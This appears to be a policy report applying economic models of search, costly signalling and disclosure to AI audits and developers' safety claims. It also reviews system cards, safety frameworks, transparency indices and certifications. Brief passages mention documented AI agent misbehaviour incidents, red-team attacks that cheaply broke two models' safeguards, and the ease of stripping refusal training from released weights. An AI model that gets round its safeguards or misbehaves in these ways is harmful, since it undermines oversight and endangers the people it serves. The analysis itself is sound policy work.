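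| Chance of suiting the hospital (t) | Payment offered | Chance of inspection | Developer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $25,000 | 53% | $0 |
| 0.5 | $27,100 | 63% | $14,300 |
| 0.75 | $34,300 | 78% | $31,800 |
| 1 | $46,100 | 100% | $53,900 |

Even the best developer offers less than the full $50,000, so developers with different values of t don't pool at that amount, and the hospital can infer t from any offer above the cutoff.

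A developer would earn less by copying a better developer's offer. If a developer with t = 0.5 offered $46,100, the hospital would certainly inspect it, but the developer's average profit would fall from $14,300 to $3,900. The best developer's average profit would also fall, from $53,900 to $45,600, if it lowered its offer to $27,100.

The result is as good as if the hospital and developers knew everything and worked together. A sale creates $200,000 of value, half for each side, so a $50,000 inspection is worthwhile for any developer with t above 0.25. With the payments, the hospital inspects exactly those developers, starting with the better one. If it had to pay the whole cost itself, it would inspect only developers with t above 0.5, even if it could see every t, because it would ignore the developer's profit.

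On average the hospital gains $53,600 and the two developers together gain $36,000, a total of $89,600. No public money is involved, and adding it could not improve the result.

### If the state pays half

If the state pays half the cost of every inspection, the hospital's bill falls to $25,000, which is also the most a developer can refund. The cutoff drops to 0.125. Every developer with t above about 0.52 offers the full $25,000, so the hospital can no longer tell these developers apart.

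The table compares this with a case where the state pays the whole bill and a case where the inspection itself costs half as much, perhaps because of better testing tools.

| | No state payment | State pays half | State pays all | Real cost falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's gain | $53,600 | $69,400 | $75,000 | $69,400 |
| Developers' gain | $36,000 | $48,400 | $75,000 | $48,400 |
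| Cost to the state | $0 | $30,700 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Total gain | $89,600 | $87,100 | $75,000 | $117,800 |

When the state pays half, the hospital gains $15,800 and the developers gain $12,400, but taxpayers spend $30,700. The net loss is $2,500, before counting any harm that taxes do to the economy.

About $1,600 of the loss comes from inspections that cost more than they are worth. Inspecting a developer with t = 0.2 creates $40,000 of value on average but takes $50,000 of work. The hospital and the developer still go ahead because together they pay only half the cost. The other $900 comes from pooling. A developer with t = 0.6 now makes the same offer as one with t = 1, so the hospital sometimes inspects the worse one first and has to pay for another inspection.

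If the state pays the whole bill, developers have nothing left to refund, so the signal disappears. The hospital then inspects in random order, and the total gain falls by $14,600 to $75,000. The hospital and the developers would still be happy with this policy, since taxpayers bear the cost.

These losses depend on the developers' payments already working perfectly. Developers might instead offer nothing, perhaps because hospitals distrust such offers. Then, if an inspection costs even slightly more than $50,000, the hospital will not search and nobody gains anything. If the state pays half, the hospital inspects in random order, and the total gain is about $75,000 after subtracting the state's costs. The subsidy is thus very valuable when developers do not signal at all, though slightly wasteful when they already signal well. The decision to fund audits therefore depends more on whether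 AI developers' signals work than on how much inspections cost.

### Making inspection cheaper

The last column of the table shows how subsidizing inspections differs from making them less expensive to carry out. The hospital and the developers face the same prices as when the state pays half, and they behave the same way. But each inspection now uses $25,000 of skilled work and computing instead of $50,000. The total gain rises by about $28,000, to $117,800, and the additional inspections, which were wasteful at $50,000 each, are now worth their cost.

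Candelas and colleagues state as a theorem that buyers and sellers both gain when c falls. They don't work through the buyers' case in their written proof, but the example is consistent with the theorem.

For AI systems, shared testing software and standard formats for documents and test records could reduce the real cost. So could standing access, which lets auditors examine a developer's systems without negotiating terms each time. Records prepared in advance might have shortened METR's visit to OpenAI.

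Such improvements cost money. In the example, a tool that halved the cost of inspection for a hundred similar hospitals would be worth building if it cost less than about $2.8 million. The government could pay for it, but so could a group of hospitals or developers.

Sellers may not want to pay for inspection, however. The model by Candelas and colleagues omits the product's price, so easier comparison cannot force sellers to charge less there. In *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (2021), where sellers set prices and buyers actively compare them, a higher inspection cost harms buyers and benefits sellers. Sellers in such a market share an interest in keeping inspection expensive, which is an argument for someone else to pay for better tools. *Greater search cost reduces prices* (2020) describes a model in which higher search costs lower prices, but acknowledges that most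 of the literature finds that they raise prices.

Sellers may also respond by changing what an inspection reveals. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (Boleslavsky and Krasteva, 2025) studies a market in which each seller designs the trial or demonstration that buyers see. Some buyers can search for free and look at every product, while others find searching costly and stop at the first one that seems good enough. Sellers have a reason to make mediocre products look slightly better so that buyers in the second group stop searching.

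When search costs are very high, sellers need to distort information only a little to keep casual buyers. If the cost falls somewhat, sellers have to distort more. This hurts careful buyers, who had relied on the sellers' information, although casual buyers still benefit from the lower cost. As the cost approaches zero, sellers reveal nearly everything. A modest public programme that made vendor demonstrations cheaper for small hospitals could therefore make the demonstrations less informative for large ones. This risk is smaller if the sellers do not control the test.

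### What buyers learn from one another

Buyers in these models learn nothing from earlier buyers, but real buyers can. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a long line of customers who see the results of previous inspections and purchases. Each inspection is a series of pass-or-fail checks. If the checks become cheaper but otherwise stay the same, customers as a group learn more in the long run and are better off.

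More thorough inspections can backfire if later customers see only the overall verdict. For example, a caterer may fail a customer's inspection because it is busy that day or cannot cater for a guest's diet. If later customers learn only that it failed, they may give up on a caterer that would have suited many of them. In a simple version of the model, where one fee pays for all the checks, publishing the result of each check avoids the problem.

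The same could happen with AI audits. A sepsis system might fail an audit because it works poorly on children. A hospital that treats only adults would want to know the reason, which a bare "fail" would leave out. An audit programme, public or private, should therefore publish which tests a system failed, except where the details would help attackers.

### When a platform sells attention

Candelas and colleagues also consider a platform where sellers buy "inspection tokens" and pass them to the buyer's AI assistant instead of paying the buyer directly. The assistant uses the tokens to cover the cost of examining a product. The platform sets the token price, p in the model.

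The paper concludes that the platform earns most by keeping the price low enough that the best sellers all offer a full refund. Buyers then inspect more than is efficient. Buyers are no worse off, but sellers lose to both the platform and the buyers.

This conclusion does not hold in the two-developer example. The platform would earn $35,700 per hospital at p = 1 and $39,500 at p = 2, and its revenue would keep rising towards $42,700 as the price increased. Developers would not pool at these prices. The cutoff would rise from 0.25 towards 0.5, so the hospital would inspect too few developers. The proof relies on a small price cut always creating a pool of sellers who offer full refunds, which does not happen here. A platform that sells attention can therefore lead to too much or too little inspection, depending on the market.

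A platform could instead rank products by quality. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models a platform that can already observe quality, and finds that giving quality more weight in recommendations benefits consumers. But before a marketplace for hospital software could rank products by safety, someone would have to measure it.

### Where AI systems differ from the model

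In the model by Candelas and colleagues, an inspection always reveals the truth, but no AI audit is certain to do so. Suppose an inspection wrongly passes 40% of unsuitable systems. A developer with t = 0.25 would then pass 55% of the time, and paying $25,000 per inspection would cost it about $45,000 per sale instead of $100,000. Weak developers could afford offers that would be too expensive if inspections were perfect, so a generous offer would be weaker evidence of quality.

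A developer can also affect what an inspection finds without lying, as OpenAI could by setting the limits of METR's investigation. In the model, the seller pays for the inspection but the buyer carries it out. A developer that pays for an audit and chooses the auditor or the questions has much more influence than that seller.

Cheap computing could also distort the signal. Every seller in the model faces the same p, but providing free computing costs a large AI company less than it costs a small one. A large offer might then reflect low costs more than confidence in the product. Even if every developer got the same discount, it would make offers less informative. In the two-developer example, if p falls from 1 to 0.5, every developer with t above about 0.43 offers a full refund.

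The model also assumes that a seller cannot raise its quality, t. In the example, a developer that improved from t = 0.5 to t = 1 would earn $39,600 more on average, which could be a strong reason to invest in safety. But this incentive would apply only to faults that the hospital's inspection could find. An offer made for last year's version of a product is also weak evidence of the quality of this year's version.

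The model also assumes that sellers know their own t. If developers are as uncertain about a risk as buyers are, their offers to pay for inspections give buyers no information about that risk.

Finally, the model includes only benefits to the buyer and the seller. It leaves out harm to third parties, which may be a separate reason for public funding. Under the model, a developer also has no reason to pay for the inspection of a system it does not plan to sell, such as the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

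## When a safety claim is believed: costly signals and disclosure

A developer can show some confidence in its system by paying for a hospital's inspection, publishing test results, promising compensation for failures or delaying a release for more testing. A careless developer can do many of the same things, so the hospital needs to know which signals to believe. Economists give two main reasons why a claim can be credible: copying it would cost a careless developer too much, or somebody can check it.

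### Signals too expensive to copy

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes job applicants who use education to persuade employers of their ability. In its example, able workers are worth 2 to the employer and less able workers are worth 1, and education costs the less able workers twice as much as it costs the able ones. Education makes nobody in the example more productive, but employers can still use it to tell who is able.

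The same numbers can describe safety spending. Suppose hospitals pay $200,000 for a system they believe is safe and $100,000 for one they believe was built carelessly. A developer can run a testing programme and publish the results, but this costs a careless developer twice as much as a safe one because it has to deal with more faults before its results look good. Half of the developers are safe, and the example ignores developers' other costs.

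If hospitals take the programme as proof of safety, a developer that runs it can charge $100,000 more. The programme costs a safe developer half as much as a careless one. If it costs the careless developer between $100,000 and $200,000, it costs the safe one between $50,000 and $100,000, so only the safe developer will run it and hospitals can tell the two apart.

| | Expensive programme | Cheap programme |
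|---|---|---|
| Cost to a safe developer | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to a careless developer | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Who runs it | Safe developers only | Everyone |
| Price with the programme | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Price without it | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| What a safe developer keeps | $140,000 | $130,000 |
| What a careless developer keeps | $100,000 | $110,000 |

The cheap programme leads to pooling. Every developer runs it, so hospitals learn nothing from it and pay the average value of $150,000. No developer stops, because one without the programme would look careless and earn only $100,000. Spence notes that a job requirement can persist in this way even though it gives employers no information.

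Both programmes cost the careless developer twice as much as the safe one, so a difference in cost is not enough to separate them. Copying the signal must also cost the careless developer more than it would gain. The difference may also need to be larger than in Spence's example. In the earlier lemons example, a safe developer can spend at most $50,000 on a signal before it loses money, while a careless one would gain $140,000 by passing its system off as safe, so a signal can separate them only if it costs the careless developer almost three times as much.

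Signals also have to be available at suitable costs. Suppose the only programmes available would cost a careless developer $100,000 or $300,000. It could copy the cheaper one and break even, while the more expensive one would cost a safe developer $150,000, which is more than it would gain. Audits could have this problem, since their estimated cost jumps from one assurance level to the next.

### Signals that work but waste money

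The expensive programme lets hospitals identify exactly which systems are safe, but it leaves both kinds of developer worse off. With no programme, every developer would earn the average price of $150,000. With it, safe developers keep $140,000 and careless ones $100,000. If hospitals came to expect a programme costing a safe developer $95,000, they would identify safe systems no better, and more money would be wasted. Spence finds that many such standards can persist, including needlessly expensive ones.

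Safe developers can gain if they are a minority. If only one in five is safe, the average price without signals is $120,000, so the programme leaves a safe developer $20,000 better off. Developers as a group still lose the $60,000 that each safe one spends.

But sorting can be valuable too. A hospital may want the safer system for intensive care, and safe developers may leave the market if they cannot prove their systems are safe. Testing can also make a system safer, whereas education in Spence's example adds nothing to a worker's output. If testing saves developers enough money, even careless ones will do it, so it will no longer show which developers are careful, but hospitals will get safer systems.

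A signal can also lose its value when it becomes easier to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it represents, and how its meaning changes as people respond to bad incentives. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* summarises a study of a job market in which AI makes expert-sounding text easy to produce. In the study, wages fall by 5% and the market shifts in favour of less able workers. A long, well-written safety report has probably become weaker evidence for the same reason.

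### Why silence can count against a developer

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that sellers may also reveal their quality without a costly signal. Both papers assume that sellers know their own quality, can prove it for free and cannot lie. Buyers also have to notice when a seller is withholding information.

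Suppose five developers have systems worth $200,000, $160,000, $120,000, $80,000 and $40,000 to a hospital.

1. If all five stay silent, hospitals pay the average, $120,000. The best developer proves its quality and charges $200,000.
2. The four silent systems are now worth $100,000 on average. The developers with the $160,000 and $120,000 systems do better by disclosing too.
3. The last two are worth $60,000 on average, so the developer with the $80,000 system also discloses.
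4. Only the worst developer is left, and hospitals know that silence means $40,000.

Vague claims do not help a seller either. In Grossman's example, a seller says that a box contains at least six apples. Buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The argument works even for a single seller whom buyers have never met and will never deal with again.

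If all the assumptions held, a law against false claims would be enough to inform buyers. Governments would not need to require disclosure or pay for it.

### When proof costs money

Now suppose that each of the five developers has to spend $50,000 on an audit to prove its quality. The best two still buy one. The developer with the $120,000 system would keep only $70,000 after an audit, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and all three receive their average value of $80,000. Hospitals can no longer assume that a silent developer is the worst, because it may have a decent system but too few customers to cover the cost of an audit.

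*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) offers an argument against subsidising audits. In its model, sellers disclose more than is best for society, and the ideal policy is to subsidise sales made without disclosure.

The example shows how disclosure can be excessive. Hospitals pay $600,000 in total for the five systems whether or not anyone discloses. The two audits together cost $100,000 and only move revenue from the developers that don't disclose to the two that do. If the state paid half the cost of each audit, the middle developer would also disclose, and total spending on audits would rise to $150,000.

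In this example, hospitals buy all five systems regardless, and the systems harm no outsiders. An audit is worth more if it keeps a dangerous system out of use. Jovanovic also warns that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

### Claims that are hard to check

Grossman contrasts a statement about a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can check, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A score on a named test is more like the diamond's weight if an outsider can rerun the test, while a statement that a model is "safe" is more like the promise. Claims about security against theft fall in between, because outsiders can check them only with special access.

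The disclosure argument assumes that somebody can check such claims cheaply. It does not cover who will train the auditors or develop the tests, so there may be a case for publicly funding that work even if developers are eager to disclose.

A claim can also be true but give buyers very little information. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this criticism of the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, a report on the model's testing and risks. If a developer runs the same tests throughout training and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, any model it releases will pass. The post infers that Anthropic decided when to stop training in roughly this way, although the system card did not state this. An outside auditor could reduce the problem by using tests that the developer has not seen.

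Where quality is too expensive to check, Grossman suggests a warranty against something both sides can observe, such as a breakdown. If a product is worth b₁ when it works and b₂ when it fails, a full warranty pays the difference after a failure:

w = b₁ − b₂

For example, if a sepsis system is worth $200,000 when it works and $50,000 when it fails, a developer offering a full warranty pays the hospital $150,000 when the system fails. The warranty costs the developer $7,500 on average if the system fails 5% of the time, and $60,000 if it fails 40% of the time.

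But a full warranty need not reveal which system is safer. In Grossman's model of a single seller, good and bad sellers both offer a full warranty, because buyers would be suspicious of anything less. The buyer is equally well off with either seller and so doesn't need to know the quality. That may be enough to protect the hospital's finances, but a regulator still can't tell from the warranty how many patients the system will harm. Grossman contrasts this with a model by Spence, in which better firms offer larger warranties and so reveal their quality.

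Grossman's basic model also assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure. But a hospital can raise it, for instance by ignoring alarms, so the hospital and the developer may disagree about who caused an injury. Some buyers also never claim on a warranty, a case that *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) examines. If hospitals claimed for only one failure in four, the careless developer's average cost would fall from $60,000 to $15,000, and offering the warranty would be weaker evidence of quality.

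### Buyers who do not notice what is missing

Milgrom points out that his main result holds only if buyers can detect any withholding. In effect, they must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller may report the most favourable ones.

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and a hospital has time to read only three of the results. The developer shows its three best. A sceptical hospital assumes that the other 17 are no better than the worst of these three. But unlike an auditor who sees all 20, it cannot tell whether the rest are nearly as good or terrible.

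Some buyers may punish openness. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's frank account of worrying behaviour by Claude Opus 4 could lead competitors to reveal less, to avoid a similar backlash. According to the disclosure argument, however, buyers would worry more about a competitor that published nothing.

Silence may also be harder to interpret when buyers want different things. In *Private disclosure*, de Meza (1984) finds that a seller may reveal too little if buyers disagree about which qualities are better. For example, a model that refuses most questions about computer attacks may suit a school but not a security company. A developer that wants to sell to both has a reason to be vague about these refusals, even if its model has no serious faults.

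Competitors are also hard to convince. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two AI labs that each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating to slow it down. In the model, even compelling warnings can fail to bring about joint action, because both labs fear losing their position in the race.

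### Developers who do not know how safe their models are

So far, we have assumed that every developer knows how safe its own system is. Suppose instead that half of all systems are worth $200,000 and half $60,000, and that a developer has to spend $30,000 on a test to find out which kind it has. An untested system is worth $130,000 on average.

If developers can hide bad results, those that test will publish good results and withhold bad ones. Hospitals cannot distinguish a hidden bad result from no test. If the price starts at $130,000, a test has an even chance of raising it by $70,000 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average gain of $35,000 exceeds the test's $30,000 cost, so every developer tests. Hospitals then realise that silence means a bad result and pay silent developers only $60,000. The average price is still $130,000, but each developer has spent $30,000 on testing.

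If the law instead requires developers to publish the result of any test they run, a tested system also sells for $130,000 on average, so developers no longer waste $30,000 on testing just to get a better price. They still test when they can use the result. For example, if a $40,000 repair turns a bad system into a good one, finding a bad system creates $100,000 of net value. The test is then worth $50,000 on average, which is more than its $30,000 cost.

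These results fit *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), which concludes that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) finds that mandatory disclosure is no longer optimal if owners know more than buyers before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure is then sometimes more efficient. This may describe AI developers better, since they usually have some idea of where their models are weak.

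Harm to outsiders creates a more serious problem. Suppose a bad system cannot be repaired and would do $200,000 of damage to people other than the hospital. Keeping it off the market would avoid that damage but lose the $60,000 the system is worth to the hospital, for a net benefit of $140,000. Since half of all systems are bad, a test is worth $70,000 to society on average. But a developer that has to publish the result gains nothing from testing, so it prefers not to test.

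Polinsky and Shavell (2012) discuss how a duty to disclose product risks and liability for hiding them can both discourage firms from looking for those risks. Paying for the test may not solve the problem, because in the example even a free test would not raise the developer's average revenue. The law might need to require developers to test as well as to publish.

Heavier penalties for silence can also discourage disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) finds that a seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increase. A plausible reason is that buyers pay a silent seller more when they expect compensation if the seller has hidden something. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) find that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news leads companies to announce less good news. They still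 conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

For some AI risks, no good test exists. If half of the developers in the example could not test, hospitals would pay about $107,000 for a system whose developer disclosed no result. A developer with a bad result could then stay silent and receive that amount for a system worth $60,000, because hospitals could not distinguish that developer from those unable to test.

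### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies a four-category classification of costly signals to AI. Two of the categories come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a paper on how states persuade each other that they are serious. Quek sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

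| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its promise | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investments in models that people can interpret more easily |

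CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down. Spence's test is stricter because it also requires that a careless developer couldn't profit by copying the signal. A $10 million testing facility, for example, costs careful and careless developers the same amount. If both expect to gain more than $10 million from looking safe, building one doesn't show which developer is careful. How a developer uses the test results would be better evidence.

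*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals here because an aggressive state would also incur them while waiting for its chance. Tied hands and reducible costs can work better because they change what the state gains by breaking its word, but the penalty has to exceed a potentially enormous gain.

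The paper also describes two problems that could affect companies. A penalty that looks large today may be small compared with the profits from a much more capable model, and a company's sincere promise may mean little to its next chief executive. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep up with growth better than a fixed sum, and a binding contract would be more likely to hold after a change of leadership.

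Quek also ran experiments on which signals people find credible. Low-cost versions of tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs were no more convincing than signals that cost nothing, but high-cost versions were more convincing. Reducible costs were the only type that increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, so they do not show that small reducible costs are reliable evidence of safety.

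### What would make a safety promise costly

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It is cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make or break, if the developer can rewrite it at will and decides for itself whether it has complied. To tie the developer's hands, the framework needs a clear threshold, an outsider who can detect a breach, and a penalty. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise:

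chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

A developer might earn $50 million by releasing a model early but face a $200 million penalty if caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is $40 million, so early release still pays. Raising the chance to 30% brings the expected penalty to $60 million, more than the developer would gain. An audit can therefore make a promise more credible by increasing the chance of detection, even if the penalty stays the same.

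The penalty also has to depend on the developer's conduct. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the US Commerce Department reserved the right in a 2026 letter to reimpose controls on Anthropic if the company broke its commitments. But the Department also allowed for controls if "circumstances change", and it set no criteria. Anthropic has less to gain from keeping its commitments if it could face controls anyway.

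A deposit could be a stronger commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its promise. A developer could do the same and get the money back after an auditor confirmed that it had followed its framework. The deposit would be a reducible cost, and a developer that planned to break its promise would expect to lose more of it.

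Delaying a release costs the developer revenue, but outsiders rarely know how much. A company loses little by announcing a delay for safety reasons if its product is not ready or it lacks the computing power to serve customers. The delay is better evidence if outsiders can confirm that the model was ready to sell and that the developer used the time to test or repair it. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected partners access. This kind of restricted release may cost less than a complete delay if the partners pay.

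A warranty passes Spence's test more easily, because in the example above it costs the careless developer eight times as much as the safe one. It must cover the failures that matter, without exclusions that make claims impossible, and the developer must be able to pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can promise $100 million of compensation knowing it would go bankrupt before paying that much. Insurance or a deposit would make the same promise more believable.

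A developer that opens its model to outsiders risks that competitors will copy it and that outsiders will find faults. Copying hurts careful and careless developers alike, but the risk from faults being found is greater for careless ones, so openness is a signal of safety. The signal is weaker if the developer chooses who may examine the model or what they may publish.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, allows the widest inspection. But Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a dangerous model's weights were kept private and a few independent auditors had deep access, a careless developer would still face much of the risk of being exposed, and criminals would not be given a copy.

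## How reliable AI developers' safety signals have been

AI developers mainly use six kinds of signal to show that their systems are safe. The signals differ in how much they cost, who can check them and how easily a careless developer could copy them.

| Signal | Cost to the developer | Who can check it | Could a careless developer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Staff and computing time for tests; bad publicity if the results are poor | Outsiders can rerun some tests on public models | Yes, by choosing easy tests or leaving out results |
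| Safety framework | Little to write, but possibly a lot to follow | Mostly the developer | Yes, if it can rewrite the framework later |
| Voluntary outside testing | Staff time, computing and the risk of a bad finding | The testers, within the agreed scope | Partly, by keeping the scope narrow |
| Certificate | Fees and preparation | The auditor | Yes, if careless applicants usually pass |
| Release delay or training pause | Lost sales or research time | Almost nobody outside the company | Yes, especially if the product was not ready |
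| Incident report | Embarrassment, lawsuits, attention from regulators | Victims, and researchers who find traces | Partly, by reporting small incidents and hiding worse ones |

### System cards

A developer can spend less on a system card by running fewer tests or describing them vaguely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 developers and found that they often published test results without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the work. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model memorized the answers.

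Disclosing incidents can also make a developer look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases of misbehavior by AI agents that METR found by having another agent search public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The search could find only what developers had published, so the counts don't show how often each developer's agents misbehave. But a customer who relied on them would avoid the developer that disclosed the most, instead of being suspicious of those that disclosed nothing.

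### Safety frameworks

Several developers' frameworks once included a promise to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold. The promise was potentially a strong signal because keeping it could have been very expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

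The companies can reasonably argue that if one careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But a promise to pause only if everyone else does requires almost nothing of a developer until the others agree. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a joint pause, but have not settled what would trigger or end it, or who would decide.

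Weakening these promises also seems to do little damage to a developer's reputation. The institute's reviewers criticised the changes, but Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place in the ranking.

The commitments that remain in the frameworks are often hard to enforce. According to the Future of Life Institute, some frameworks lack numerical thresholds or independent audits. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic commits to third-party audits in its framework, which should make its other promises easier to check.

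### Three attempts to score developers

Researchers have tried to compare developers by scoring many signals at once.

| | White House commitments | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 100 indicators | 37 indicators, with grades from seven experts |
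| Average | 53% | 41 out of 100 | 1.3 out of 4.3, or D+ |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, F |

Fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple made the same promises in 2024. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who report faults. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at what each company had itself published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept these promises. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially agreed on 76% of the scores.

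All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private, and some of the 16 mostly do not develop their own models. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises had changed companies' behaviour.

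The Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, from the data and computing power behind a model to how people use it. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

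Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Large developers would then publish similar amounts whatever the quality of their safety work, which is close to pooling. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics about which companies are most secretive.

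EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticised the index's first edition in 2023 for rewarding companies that could afford to write a lot of documents. GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. Releasing a model's weights and training data earned only three points. The critics had ties to BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought deserved a much higher score. The index's researchers have since revised the indicators, so these examples may no longer apply. The broader objection still applies, because publishing documents about a product's harms does not make the product safer or tell customers much about it.

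For the AI Safety Index, experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. They relied on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute says it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though a careful company might have done neither.

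eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, finds it contradictory that Anthropic came first while facing questions about whether the US military used its technology in a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The index does include military use, but a company can make up for a poor result there with good ones elsewhere.

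The rankings also differ. IBM came far ahead of everyone on transparency but scored an average 53% on the White House promises. OpenAI came first on those promises, but of the six companies in every edition of the Transparency Index, only Meta now scores lower than OpenAI. These differences are not surprising, since the studies cover different years and questions, but they mean a developer can usually find at least one score to advertise.

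### Outside testing

A careless developer faces more risk from outside testing than from its own because it doesn't write up the results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI (2026) reports attacking the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Two withstood the attacks, and the other two were broken cheaply. Customers could not have made this comparison from the models' system cards because each card was based on different tests.

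FAR.AI could test those models because they were available to outsiders. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or investigate an incident, as METR needed OpenAI's. In the White House study, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with agreements that let US government testers examine their models directly. Wan and colleagues also found that only some developers let outsiders test a model before release.

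A careless developer can reduce its risk of an unfavourable report by limiting what outsiders examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai uses the example to criticise the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Desai runs an audit firm and would probably gain from stricter rules, but a customer can check the point by reading what a report covers.

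### Certificates: ISO 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and risk assessments. Certification usually takes two stages. Auditors first read the organisation's documents and then check whether it follows them.

Estimates of the cost of certification vary widely. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, gives a range from £8,000 to more than £50,000, while the consultancy Elevate Consult gives one from $85,000 to $650,000, perhaps because one counts only the auditor's fee and the other includes staff time spent preparing. AI CERTs names Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies with certificates. Companies this large can easily afford even the highest estimate, so their willingness to pay doesn't show how confident they are in their safety.

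The certificate also covers the management system, not the AI's behaviour. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* contrasts it with AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents that includes technical tests. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Fin, a company with AIUC-1 certification, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process typically takes four to ten weeks. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months.

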